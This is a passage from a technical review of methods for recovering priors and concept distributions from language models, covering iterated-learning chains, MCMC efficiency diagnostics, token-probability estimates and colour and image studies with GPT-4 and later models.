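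The method comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied learners who follow Bayes' rule and share the same prior. They showed that if each learner samples a language from its posterior, the distribution of languages converges to the prior, however much data passes from one learner to the next.

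### Why should the chain return the prior?

Let h be the lifespan (the hypothesis) and d the age (the data). The likelihood p(d|h) is the probability of meeting the man at age d if he lives to h. Each round draws d from p(d|h) and then h from the posterior p(h|d). These are the two conditional distributions of the joint distribution p(d|h)·p(h), so the procedure is Gibbs sampling with two variables. Its stationary distribution is that joint distribution. Summing over all ages gives p(h), so at stationarity the lifespans follow the prior.

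For example, suppose a respondent believes that 20% of men die at 50 and the rest at 80. If a man is over 50, the respondent predicts 80. Any age up to 50 has a likelihood of 1/50 if the man dies at 50 and 1/80 if he dies at 80, so Bayes' rule gives death at 50 a probability of 0.286. After a prediction of 50, the next age is always 50 or less, so the respondent predicts 50 again with probability 0.286. After a prediction of 80, the next age is 50 or less only 62.5% of the time, so the probability of predicting 50 is 0.179. These two probabilities keep the share of 50s constant only when it is 20%, as in the prior.

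Feeding estimates back reveals the prior only if the respondent samples from the posterior. The prompt for GPT-4 asks what age "you predict he might reach" and requests a single number, which sounds more like a request for a best guess than for a sample. A respondent who always gave the more probable lifespan would say 80 at every age, and the shorter lifespans would disappear from the results. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners pick the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior.

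The respondent must also use the same likelihood as the program. Someone might instead reason from a life table that all men reach 30, so a 30-year-old still has a 20% chance of dying at 50. The share of 50s in the chain would then settle at 13.5%. This is the share of men alive at any one time in a stable population who will die at 50, and it differs from 20% because longer-lived men are overrepresented among the living. In general, life-table answers make the chain return a distribution proportional to h·p(h). The difference is modest for lifespans but could be large for a quantity such as film revenue, where a few values are many times the typical one.

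### The priors recovered from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity, using an April 2024 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. They treated the 100 final estimates as the recovered prior. According to a Mann–Whitney test, the chains converged after one round for coin flips, two for lifespans, three for cake baking times, five for film running times, eight for pharaohs' reigns, 10 for poem lengths and 11 for film revenues.

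The coin result shows a weakness of this test, which mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. The predicted rates of heads kept spreading towards 0 and 1 long after the first round. Because they spread in both directions, the test would find little change.

The most informative experiment tested GPT-4's estimates of causal strength. A prompt described 16 DNA fragments that had not been exposed to a protein and 16 that had, and gave the number in each group whose gene was switched on. GPT-4 then estimated two strengths: w₀, the probability that background causes switch the gene on, and w₁, the probability that the protein does. In this generative version, if the two act independently, an exposed gene is on with probability 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). In a preventive version, the protein switched genes off, and the probability was w₀(1 − w₁). A program used GPT-4's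 estimates to simulate two new groups of fragments for the next round. The chains started from strengths of 0.3 or 0.7 and converged after seven rounds in the generative version and eight in the preventive one.

Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 for separate causal judgements, with groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments. They calculated what a Bayesian reasoner would answer under three priors: the recovered one, a flat one, and a "sparse and strong" one, which comes from research on people and favours a few powerful causes. The error below is the root-mean-square difference between the calculated answers and GPT-4's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

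| Version | Measure | Flat prior | Sparse and strong | Recovered prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Generative | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Preventive | Error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Preventive | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Compared with assuming nothing, the recovered prior reduced the error by 0.02 in the generative case and increased it by 0.01 in the preventive case. Its higher correlation in the preventive case suggests that it captured some of the pattern in GPT-4's judgements but got their level or range wrong. Some error is unavoidable, because the calculation predicts the posterior average, and the answers of a model that samples would scatter around that average. Even so, these results give only modest support to the claim that the chain found the prior GPT-4 uses.

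The human results were available only as published graphs, so the comparisons with people were visual. The causal priors looked similar, including under four other cover stories, such as whether music makes dogs wag their tails. The peaks also matched for all six everyday quantities. People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's estimates were more realistic. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors were often less variable than people's. Giving best guesses instead of sampling from the posterior could produce that difference even if the underlying priors were the same.

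### Events that have not happened

Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to the arrival of superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a Mars colony. When they asked GPT-4 about these directly, it usually responded with an apology for being unable to predict them, or with a range as wide as 2040 to 2100. For the chain, they split each event into two stages. For AI, they had GPT-4 suppose that AI reaches human level by a given year and asked when it might surpass people in all areas. They then drew a new year for the first stage, uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

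GPT-4 may have answered these prompts because they were hypothetical and required a single year with no explanation. If so, the chain did not overcome the refusals. The uniform draw is also a strong assumption, because someone who expects superhuman AI soon after human-level AI does not think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year before superhuman AI.

Because of this, the medians may not reflect beliefs about when either stage will happen. A respondent could have no opinion about those dates and always add ten years to the date in the prompt. If its last answer was 2044, the next first-stage date would be 2034 on average, and its next answer would again be 2044 on average. The chain would settle into a spread of dates with a median of about 2043, close to the GPT-4 result for superhuman AI. That median would come from the respondent's belief about the gap between the stages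 and the program's choice of 2024 as the earliest date.

### How repeating a proportion imitates a prior

Cui and Yu similarly object that, in the coin experiment, a respondent that merely repeats the proportion of heads it has just seen also ends at all heads or all tails. A short calculation gives the probability of each ending and the speed of the drift.

Let θ be the rate the model reports. The program simulates ten flips at that rate, so the expected proportion of heads in the next prompt is also θ, and the average proportion doesn't change from round to round. A chain that starts from three heads in ten eventually gets stuck at all heads or all tails. Since its expected proportion of heads is still 0.3, it ends at all heads with probability 0.3 and at all tails with probability 0.7.

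The speed follows from the quantity θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 at either extreme. The proportion of heads in ten flips has an average of θ and a variance of θ(1 − θ)/10. The expected product of the proportions of heads and tails is therefore θ(1 − θ) minus that variance, or 0.9θ(1 − θ). After 12 rounds, 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the original value remains on average.

Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from rates θ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for which θ(1 − θ) averages 0.22. Twelve rounds of pure repetition would reduce this average to 0.06, well below the 0.17 of a flat distribution. Because the starting rates average 0.5, the chains would gather equally near 0 and 1, forming a symmetrical U shape much like the one GPT-4 produced.

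GPT-4's coin chain also resembles human chains less than it first seems to, because the human chains that went to the extremes, as GPT-4's did, were about words. In *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009), participants learned two made-up names for an object, then chose between the names ten times, and the next participant learned from those choices. By the fourth generation, everyone used only one name per object. In a separate experiment with coins, the first participant in each chain saw a nine-to-one split, but nine of the ten chains moved towards an even split within five generations.

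Reali and Griffiths had also pointed out that the chain does not converge to the respondents' prior if they report a single best estimate. They showed that such a chain is equivalent to a model of genetic drift, in which a gene can take over a small population by chance. Reporting a single estimate can instead make the estimates less spread out than the prior. For example, a respondent with a flat prior who reports the posterior average and sees seven heads in ten flips gives an estimate of 67 in 100, and the chain's estimates end up with a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of the prior's 0.29.

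### What does changing the starting value show?

Cui and Yu propose running the chain from several starting values. A respondent that samples from a posterior should reach the same distribution from any start, while the respondent that repeats proportions ends at all heads more often when it starts with more heads. They tested six models from 2024 at a temperature of 1, starting the coin chains from different numbers of heads between zero and ten.

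| Model | Did the starting value matter? | Where the coin chains settled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, in proportion to the start |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | A bell shape around one half |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No | A bell shape around one half |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | Mostly low rates of heads |
| GPT-4o | No | All heads |
| Gemma-2-2B | Similar to GPT-4o | Away from all heads |

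On lifespans, each of the six models gave similar distributions from every start.

GPT-4o passes the coin test, but its result is hard to accept as a belief that coins always land heads. Cui and Yu found that it avoids predicting zero heads, so a run of ten tails no longer traps the chain. Suppose a respondent repeats every proportion it sees, except that after ten tails it predicts five heads in 100. By the same argument as before, the chain then has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching ten heads before it returns to ten tails. It may return to ten tails many times, but it can never leave ten heads, so every chain eventually ends there. One unusual answer to one prompt therefore determines the whole recovered distribution. Cui and Yu also attribute GPT-4o's result to the procedure, and suggest that the model may be nearly deterministic except in such special cases.

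Agreement between chains with different starting values is weak evidence of sampling. The starting value stops affecting a chain whenever the chain can get from any state to any other, and Choi and colleagues note that this holds even if the model's answers aren't consistent with any joint distribution. Chains can also agree when the answers are fixed. Those of the respondent who always adds ten years do, because each uniform draw halves the influence of the previous answer on average.

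The lifespan test has the same problem. For a man of known age, the lifespan with the highest likelihood is his current age, since p(d|h) = 1/h is largest when h is smallest. A respondent who always gave that answer would send the chain down to age 1 from every start and pass the test without sampling anything. Cui and Yu rightly observe that the models did not answer this way, but the evidence for this is the predictions themselves, not the agreement between chains with different starting values. That agreement could equally come from a model that always predicts 78 for younger men and adds a few years for older ones.

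A genuine sampler may also produce a chain that depends on its starting point. The prior that best fitted the human word chains in Reali and Griffiths was extremely concentrated near 0 and 1. A perfect Bayesian with that prior, starting from three heads in ten, would still average 31% heads after 12 rounds, and would need about 130 rounds to get halfway from 30% to 50%. In a short experiment, it would look almost exactly like a respondent that repeats the proportions it is shown. Dependence on the starting point therefore rules out Gibbs sampling only if the chain is long enough for a Gibbs sampler to have converged, although Cui and Yu argue that such dependence is sufficient by itself.

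There is more evidence about GPT-4o-mini, because the share of its chains ending at all heads closely followed the line that pure repetition predicts. Another test would be to give a model the same prompt many times. After seven heads in ten, a posterior sampler with a flat prior would give answers with a standard deviation of about 13 heads in 100, whereas a model that repeats proportions would answer 70 every time.

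### Estimating a prior without a chain

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) uses a newer method that doesn't feed estimates back to the model. It works from the token probabilities of a fixed set of answers. For each prompt, the method compares the log-probability of every answer with that of a reference answer. It models this difference as the sum of a preference that is the same for all prompts, an adjustment for the evidence in that prompt, and noise. Converting the shared preferences back into probabilities gives the estimated prior.

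One test of this used three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models and a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models had to name the shift, but the strings were random letters, so nothing favoured any of the 26 possible answers. All three models still had clear preferences, which differed between models.

This method doesn't require the model to sample its answers or follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues present the prior as a summary of the model's preferences and do not assume that the model stores or uses it. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer provide. Random strings also make the evidence adjustment zero, but for a lifespan question the researcher would have to specify how strongly each age favours each lifespan, much as the chain's designer has to choose a likelihood.

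## Which method needs the fewest queries?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods reproduce human colours with GPT-4 more efficiently than static ones, meaning that the chains came closer to people's colours for a given number of queries. A researcher may also care about how many tokens and stimuli those queries use and how long they take, and a method that uses the least of one can use a lot of another.

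Queries differ greatly in length. A pairwise choice needs only a one-token answer, such as "A", but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. Cherep and colleagues report over a billion tokens for more than 2.5 million queries, or roughly 400 tokens per query.

Images take time to generate, unlike colour codes. A chain of 2,000 queries in the image study needs about 2,200 images, which take about 26 minutes to generate at the reported 0.7 seconds each, not including the time the model takes to answer. Cherep and colleagues ran 40 copies of the image generator in parallel.

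Waiting time depends on which queries can run at the same time. A researcher can send all the direct prompts or yes-or-no questions at once, if the provider allows it, but must run the steps of a chain in order. At two seconds per answer, a single chain of 2,000 queries takes about 67 minutes, while four parallel chains of 500 take about 17 minutes.

Splitting the query budget among more chains saves time but wastes queries, because every chain has its own burn-in. If we discard the first 20 states of each chain, four chains waste 80 of 2,000 queries, and a hundred chains of 20 states waste all of them. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains. For many short chains, *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of sampling methods, describes a nested version of R-hat that sorts the chains into groups and compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

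### How many independent draws is a chain worth?

Let ρₜ be the autocorrelation between states t steps apart. The effective sample size of a chain of n states is

n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

If the autocorrelation shrinks by the same factor ρ at every step, the sum in the inner brackets is ρ/(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The three-colour chain had an autocorrelation of 0.40 after one step and 0.17 after two, which is close to this pattern. Five hundred of its states therefore estimate the share of deep red about as precisely as 214 independent draws would. As Vehtari and colleagues point out, the same chain can be much less efficient for another quantity, such as the share of a rare colour.

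In the image study, each combination of model and concept had ten chains of 2,000 queries. Each chain updated ten sliders in turn, so each slider had 200 updates per chain and 2,000 across all ten chains. Average one-step autocorrelations ranged from 0.58 to 0.88, depending on the model and type of image.

To use these figures, we need to know whether a "step" is a query or an update of that particular slider. A slider keeps its value in nine queries out of ten because the chain is updating the others, so its autocorrelation from one query to the next should be at least about 0.9. All the reported values are lower, which suggests that a step is an update. They also fit the autocorrelation we would expect per update, which should roughly equal the share of rejected proposals. Across the 16 combinations of model and image type, the average autocorrelation and the median acceptance rate add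 up to between 0.94 and 1.03.

If we count by update, 2,000 updates are equivalent to about 530 independent draws at ρ = 0.58 and 130 at ρ = 0.88. With 20,000 queries, that is roughly 40 to 160 queries per draw. Cherep and colleagues discarded 30% of the chain as burn-in by default in their bell-curve version. Discarding the same share here would leave about 370 draws at ρ = 0.58 and 90 at ρ = 0.88, or about 54 and 224 queries per draw. Vehtari and colleagues recommend more than 400 draws.

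### When the chains disagree

Even these estimates are optimistic for some models. A chain that moves freely within one region can have low autocorrelation without ever visiting the others, because within-chain autocorrelation only measures how quickly a chain moves around its own average. Vehtari and colleagues therefore include the differences between chains when they estimate effective sample size. If the chains are stuck at separate peaks, this estimate falls to about the number of peaks found.

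R-hat gives a rough version of this correction. Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, show that R-hat for m chains is approximately √(1 + m/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size, so ESS ≈ m/(R-hat² − 1). Cherep and colleagues split each chain in half to calculate R-hat, so m is 20. The table gives both estimates for their art images. The R-hat estimate uses the median R-hat for each model, and the autocorrelation estimate uses all 2,000 updates.

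| Model | Draws estimated from autocorrelation | Draws estimated from R-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 454 | 328 |
| GPT-5.4 | 367 | 162 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 151 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 128 | 14 |

For Claude, the gap between the two estimates is about what a 30% burn-in would produce. For Qwen and Gemini, the second estimate is about a tenth of the first, and each draw takes over 1,400 queries. Longer chains might help, but these results contain little information about how the two models' preferences are spread.

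The R-hat estimate can be too high as well. In one of Vats and Knudson's tests, the target had two equal peaks, and five chains with small steps all started at the same one. After 4,100 steps, they passed a threshold far stricter than 1.1, although none had reached the other peak.

### Does fast convergence mean a better result?

In the GPT-4 colour study, the pairwise chain converged more slowly than the fill-in Gibbs chain but matched people more closely overall. The Gibbs chain converged in about ten iterations, which provide little data. Each iteration fills in one number, so ten iterations across four chains produce only about 13 new values for each colour dimension. That may be enough to find a typical colour but is too few to measure the spread.

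With four chains, a convergence threshold of 1.1 for R-hat corresponds to only about 19 independent draws, or five per chain. An average estimated from that many draws would still have a standard error of 23% of the distribution's standard deviation. Vats and Knudson calculate that a 95% confidence interval with a total width of one tenth of a standard deviation requires 1,537 independent draws.

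Effective sample size also doesn't show when a model converges quickly because its answers barely vary. Suppose the model always fills in a hue near 350, a saturation near 80 and a lightness near 50, with a random variation of one unit. The autocorrelation is close to zero, so each new value counts as an independent draw. A chain of 500 queries would then have an effective sample size of about 167 for each of the three dimensions, even if the model's own distribution were far wider. Effective sample size therefore measures how precisely a chain estimates its own stationary distribution, which may not be p(x|c).

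### Replacing answers with token probabilities

These methods use some of their queries only to average out the randomness of the model's answers. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, avoid some of these queries by recording the probability of each option at the token where the model names its choice. They call these probabilities the model's belief, but don't claim that models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

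Their example is a choice between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. A reply might begin "I would choose" or "Based on the information provided", and the probability of Pampers can depend on the opening. Let b be the probability of Pampers given the text so far, rescaled so that the three options add up to 1. After any given opening, the model chooses Pampers with probability b, so the mean of b over all openings equals the share of replies that choose Pampers. This requires sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, with a temperature of 1 and no restriction on the tokens.

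The two measures have the same mean, but b varies less. If we score a reply as 1 for Pampers and 0 otherwise, the variance of that score is

Var(b) + E[b(1 − b)]

The second term comes from the random draw of the final token, and recording b removes it. For example, if half the openings give b = 0.6 and the other half 0.8, the share of Pampers is 0.7 and the score has a variance of 0.21. The variance of b is only 0.01, so one recorded probability estimates the share as precisely as the average of 21 sampled choices.

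Sun and Zhang tested the method on GPT-4o with 16 prices for Pampers and 1,000 replies at each price. On average, the variance of the choices was 24 times that of the probabilities. They then estimated how strongly a price rise reduced demand. To get within 10% of the full-data estimate 95% of the time, they needed five replies per price with probabilities and 93 with choices. To get within 5%, they needed 16 and 383 respectively. With GPT-5.2, the saving was smaller, about sixfold.

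In direct sampling, a researcher could weight each proposed colour by the token probability of "yes" instead of repeating the question. This would save few queries if the model were certain of its answer for nearly every colour. In a chain, token probabilities give the exact chance of each move, but successive states are still correlated.

Even where token probabilities are available, the interface may return only a few of them. The one Sun and Zhang used returned at most the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for three options but not for 360 hues. Asking the model to state its choice probabilities is no substitute. When Sun and Zhang tried this, the demand curve differed markedly from the one based on GPT-4o's actual choices.

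Written reasoning creates a different problem, because the model has often settled on an answer before it reaches the final token. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens from five models came after a trial answer first matched the final one. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning made the probabilities of the answer tokens a worse guide to whether the answer was correct. In one example, the model became more confident in 3 inches as its reasoning settled on that answer, although the correct length was 2 inches.

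Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces lead to A and half to B, and each trace ends with a probability of 0.99 for its own conclusion. A single reply would make the model look almost certain, although it chooses each option half the time. Averaging the probabilities over many replies still gives the right share, but the variance per reply is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for counting answers, so it needs almost as many replies. Counting the answers from separate traces therefore works about as well in this case, and it needs no token probabilities. In a related use, Welch and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable sign of correctness after reasoning.

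### What could 2,000 queries buy?

A simple invented concept allows a direct comparison of the methods. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Each feature has a range of acceptable values that covers a fifth of its scale. All acceptable items are equally probable, and no others have any probability.
- The features are independent of each other.
- The model behaves as each method requires. It draws at random when asked for a value, accepts every acceptable item and rejects every other, and chooses evenly between two acceptable items.
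- Every chain starts at an acceptable item, so none needs a burn-in.
- A local proposal moves each feature it changes by a uniformly random amount, up to a limit chosen to minimise the autocorrelation.

The table gives the number of independent draws that 2,000 queries would be worth for estimating the average of one feature.

| Method | Three features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, separate calls | 2,000 | 2,000 |
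| Direct sampling | 16 | 0.0002 |
| Pairwise chain, all features change, uniform proposals | 4 | None |
| Pairwise chain, all features change, local proposals | At most 104 | At most 16 |
| Choices that change one feature, uniform proposals | 35 | 11 |
| Choices that change one feature, local proposals | At most 101 | At most 30 |
| Fill-in Gibbs sampling | 667 | 200 |

Direct sampling keeps one proposal in 5³ = 125 with three features and one in about 10 million with ten. A pairwise chain with uniform proposals does worse, because the model chooses an acceptable proposal only half the time and the chain counts the current item again whenever the proposal loses. When the chain changes one feature at a time, the model accepts one uniform proposal in ten, as in the slider example, so the autocorrelation per update is 0.9. Each feature gets about 667 updates when there are three features and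 200 when there are ten, which are equivalent to 35 and 11 independent draws under the formula.

For local proposals, the one-step autocorrelation is 1 minus the average squared change divided by twice the variance. When three features change together, the best limit on the size of each change is about two thirds of the width of the acceptable range, which gives an autocorrelation of 0.90. With ten features, the best limit is about a third of the width, and the autocorrelation is 0.98. Changing one feature at a time allows a limit of 0.89 of the width and an autocorrelation of 0.74 per update, but each feature is updated less often. Overall, changing one at a time works about as well as changing all together for three features, and better for ten. These figures are upper bounds because the autocorrelation fades more slowly at longer distances than the formula assumes.

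The ranking also depends on how broad the concept is. If half of each feature's scale were acceptable, direct sampling would keep 250 items if there were three features and two if there were ten. With three features, it would beat all the choice-based chains, and its queries could run in parallel.

Starting from random items would add the most queries to the chains that change every feature. Under these assumptions, all unacceptable items are equally bad, so the model's choices don't move the chain towards acceptable items until it happens to propose one. With ten features, finding one could take millions of queries. A real model may prefer the better of two poor matches, which would move the chain towards the right region much sooner.

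Direct prompting and fill-in Gibbs sampling, the top two rows, rely on the model to produce random values, which models often fail to do. Fill-in Gibbs sampling also loses much of its advantage when features are strongly linked, as with ripe and unripe strawberries.

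## How close does the recovered distribution come to a reference?

A method that uses few queries can still recover the wrong distribution. The main evidence on accuracy is the GPT-4 colour study of January 2024. It seems to be the only published experiment that runs direct prompting, direct sampling, a pairwise chain and fill-in Gibbs sampling on one model and compares all four with human data.

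Zhu and colleagues took six objects from the human experiment and, for each one, ran direct prompting once and the other three methods four times, with 500 iterations per run. They divided the colour space into 1,800 boxes, each covering 20 degrees of hue, 10 points of saturation and 10 points of lightness. The table gives the squared Hellinger distance between GPT-4's colour distribution and people's, followed in brackets by the distance between their peaks, or most common colours. Lower is better for both. Figures for the other three methods are averages over the four runs.

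| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Pairwise chain | Fill-in Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 (9.2) | 0.96 (4.6) | 0.85 (4.0) | 0.95 (7.7) |
| Lemon | 1.00 (13.5) | 0.99 (5.0) | 0.95 (3.2) | 1.00 (9.3) |
| Strawberry | 0.80 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.5) | 0.93 (4.7) | 0.93 (9.1) |
| Grass | 1.00 (6.3) | 0.99 (5.9) | 0.98 (5.5) | 0.99 (6.5) |
| Eggshell | 0.98 (3.7) | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.96 (5.7) | 0.87 (3.6) |
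| Lavender | 1.00 (5.4) | 0.87 (3.8) | 0.81 (5.8) | 0.97 (3.6) |
| Average | 0.96 (7.2) | 0.96 (5.0) | 0.91 (4.8) | 0.95 (6.6) |

Every recovered distribution is far from the human one. The average squared Hellinger distance between the pairwise chain's colour distributions and people's was 0.91. Total variation is always at least as large as squared Hellinger distance, so on average they shared at most 9% of their probability. For the two static methods, they shared at most about 4%.

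The peak distances are harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues do not give a unit for them. If the unit is raw colour values, direct sampling's average of 5.0 is surprisingly small. The closest of 500 random colours lies about 11 units from any given point on average, so the peak would have to come from smoothing over many accepted colours. If the unit is one box, the 13.5 for lemon would put GPT-4's lemon at least 100 degrees of hue away from people's. Neither unit fits the figures easily, so they are safer for ranking the methods than for judging how similar the colours look.

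### Do adaptive methods beat static ones?

The table shows that the pairwise chain did best. Its distribution was the closest to people's for four of the six objects, and its peak was also the closest for four, though not the same four. Compared with direct sampling alone, its distribution was closer for five objects and tied for strawberry. Zhu and colleagues conclude more broadly that the two adaptive methods clearly outperform the two static ones, but the table supports only the narrower claim about the pairwise chain.

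Gibbs sampling is also adaptive, but its results barely differ from those of direct sampling. Each came closer to people's distribution for two objects, and they tied on the other two. Gibbs sampling has a slightly lower average only because of eggshell. Without that object, direct sampling would have the lower average, at 0.95 compared with 0.97. Direct sampling also had the closer peak for four of the six objects.

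Six objects are too few to be confident even about the pairwise chain. If the chain and direct sampling were equally good, one of them would still win all five untied comparisons about 6% of the time. Each method also used only one prompt, so the wording may explain some of the differences.

In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, slider chains clearly beat pairwise chains with human participants, but with GPT-4 the pairwise chain beat the fill-in version of the slider. The GPT-4 result is surprising because the human reference came from slider chains, which might have favoured the method that imitates them most closely. One possible reason is that GPT-4 gave its best value for the missing number each time, while people's settings varied.

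The version published later in 2024 is more cautious in places. In it, Zhu and colleagues call colour a case study and say that further work should test whether models use these human-like representations to solve other tasks. They also warn that a bias towards answering "yes" could affect direct sampling. In a footnote, they mention a reviewer's suggestion to start the pairwise chain from the colour GPT-4 gives when asked directly, which could help when a chain's early states count towards the result.

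### How far apart are two samples from the same distribution?

Some of the distance in the table would remain even if GPT-4 and people had identical distributions. If all 1,800 boxes were equally likely and we drew two samples of 500 colours, each sample would land in about 437 boxes, and the two would have only about 106 in common. The squared Hellinger distance between the samples would be about 0.76, although the true distance is zero.

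In general, let K be the number of equally likely boxes and let n and m be the sizes of the two samples. If A and B are the numbers of draws from each sample that land in a given box, the average distance is approximately

1 − K·E[√A]·E[√B] / √(nm)

where A and B follow Poisson distributions with averages n/K and m/K. The result depends heavily on how many boxes the colours occupy and on the smaller of the two samples.

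The human sample was small. *Gibbs Sampling with People* ran five chains of 30 steps per word, so the reference contains 150 colours per object if it consists of the averaged settings. Direct sampling may have produced even fewer, about ten per run at an acceptance rate of 2%. The table shows the distance to expect from sampling noise alone.

| Equally likely boxes | 500 and 500 draws | 500 and 150 draws | 10 and 150 draws |
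|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

A strawberry's colours should occupy closer to 36 boxes than 1,800. If so, noise would account for little of the distance for the chains and direct prompting, and most of the pairwise chain's 0.93 must have another cause. The true noise floor is somewhat higher than the one in the table, because successive states of a chain resemble each other. In the human chains, each step changed only one of the three colour dimensions.

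With 36 boxes and ten accepted colours, a perfect direct sampler would have a distance of 0.53, while a perfect chain would have a distance of about 0.05. The smaller sample alone would therefore roughly halve direct sampling's overlap with people's colours, measured as one minus the distance. The GPT-4 results show about the same ratio, with an average overlap of 0.04 for direct sampling and 0.09 for the pairwise chain. The chain's advantage could therefore come entirely from its larger sample. That helps a researcher with a limited number of queries, but it does not show that pairwise choices are more accurate than yes-or-no answers.

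Two simple changes would make the comparison more informative. The first is to pool the four runs before calculating the distance. Zhu and colleagues calculated it for each run of 500 and averaged the results, but pooling runs of equal size never gives a larger squared Hellinger distance than averaging does. For two samples spread over 1,800 boxes, going from 500 to 2,000 draws each would lower the floor from 0.76 to 0.37. The second change is to split the human chains into two groups and measure the distance between them, which would show how well a perfect imitation of people could score.

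### Averaged settings and circular hues

The human reference is also narrower than individual people's judgements, because each step of the human chains passed on an average of several slider settings. Suppose a model's colours matched single settings exactly, with a bell-shaped spread in each dimension. The squared Hellinger distance between two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ is

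1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²))

With ten settings per average, this gives 0.24 in one dimension and 0.56 in three independent dimensions combined. A model that matched individual people perfectly would therefore score 0.56, or 0.36 with five settings per average.

This favours methods whose answers cluster near the right colour, which may partly explain why direct prompting did best on strawberry. The human experiment also included slider chains without averaging, which would be a fairer reference for the spread.

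Hue causes its own problems because it is circular, with strawberry reds on both sides of 0. If a program treats hue as a straight line, a pairwise chain with small steps can cross between them only by a large random jump. Harrison and colleagues let their human chains wrap around the ends of the scale and averaged hues on the circle, so that the average of 350 and 10 is 0 rather than 180. Wrapping makes less sense for saturation and lightness, since a step past white becomes black, but they accepted this because their target colours were mostly away from those ends.

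Hue is hardly visible in very light or very dark colours, so Harrison and colleagues left words such as "eggshell" and "chocolate" out of their plots of hue. The 1,800 boxes still separate such colours by hue. If the colours people chose for "eggshell" were spread evenly over all 18 hue ranges and GPT-4's were always in one of them, the distance would be at least 0.76, even if all the colours looked the same. A colour space such as CIELAB, in which equal distances look about equally different, would largely avoid this problem.

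The participants also saw colours on a screen, whereas GPT-4 read and wrote numbers. A model could represent the colour of a lemon accurately and still score badly because it doesn't reliably match numbers, such as a saturation of 70, to the colours they describe.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison on a later model?

No published study appears to have replicated the four-way comparison on a newer model. The closest is the colour-tile check by Cherep and colleagues, in which Qwen3-VL's choices led to the expected colours for all eight words used in the human experiment.

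They judged this by eye and reported no distance from the human colours, although they chose the words to allow that comparison. With 20,000 choices per word, ten times as many as GPT-4 made, these chains could estimate the distance much better than the original study. The check covers one model and one method, so it doesn't show how the methods rank.

Newer models may have learned more about colour. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) tested how often models matched people's associations between words and colours, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the median success rate was 16% to 70% for GPT-4o with images, and 4.5% to 39% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The intervals overlap, but success rates generally rose from older to newer models. If that trend has continued, current models are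 probably closer to people than the GPT-4 table shows, whichever method one uses.

The original team's next study, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), used gambles instead of colours. The team ran a pairwise chain of 3,000 choices with Google's Gemma-2-9B, using gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. They also asked the model directly for each gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum it would accept instead. The chain gave a more detailed map of the model's preferences than the stated sums did.

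With no human reference for either map, Zhu and colleagues used each map to find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked its preference for a gamble, then pushed the activity along that direction. Both directions changed the model's choices between risky and safe options, and the one from the chain gave more control overall. This suggests that the chain's map contains real information about the model's attitude to risk. But the chain and the first test both consisted of choices between gambles, which gave the chain an advantage on that test.

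The other map may also be coarse because the researchers turned the stated sums of money into a distribution by scaling them to add up to 1. A respondent who values every gamble at its average payout might state $100 for the best gamble and an average of $50 across all gambles, so the best gamble would get only twice the average weight. The same respondent might choose the best gamble over an average one nearly every time, and the chain would then give it far more weight.

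### What did the image study find?

Cherep and colleagues ran their one-feature-at-a-time chains on four models and 23 concepts from four domains: faces, art, physical properties of objects, and whether an image is authentic. They summarised each slider by its median, where 0.5 means no preference for either end. The table gives some of the strongest and most varied results.

| Concept | Slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 235B |
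|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | Eyeglasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fun | Smiling | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Attractive | East Asian | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Criminal | Masculine, receding hairline | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
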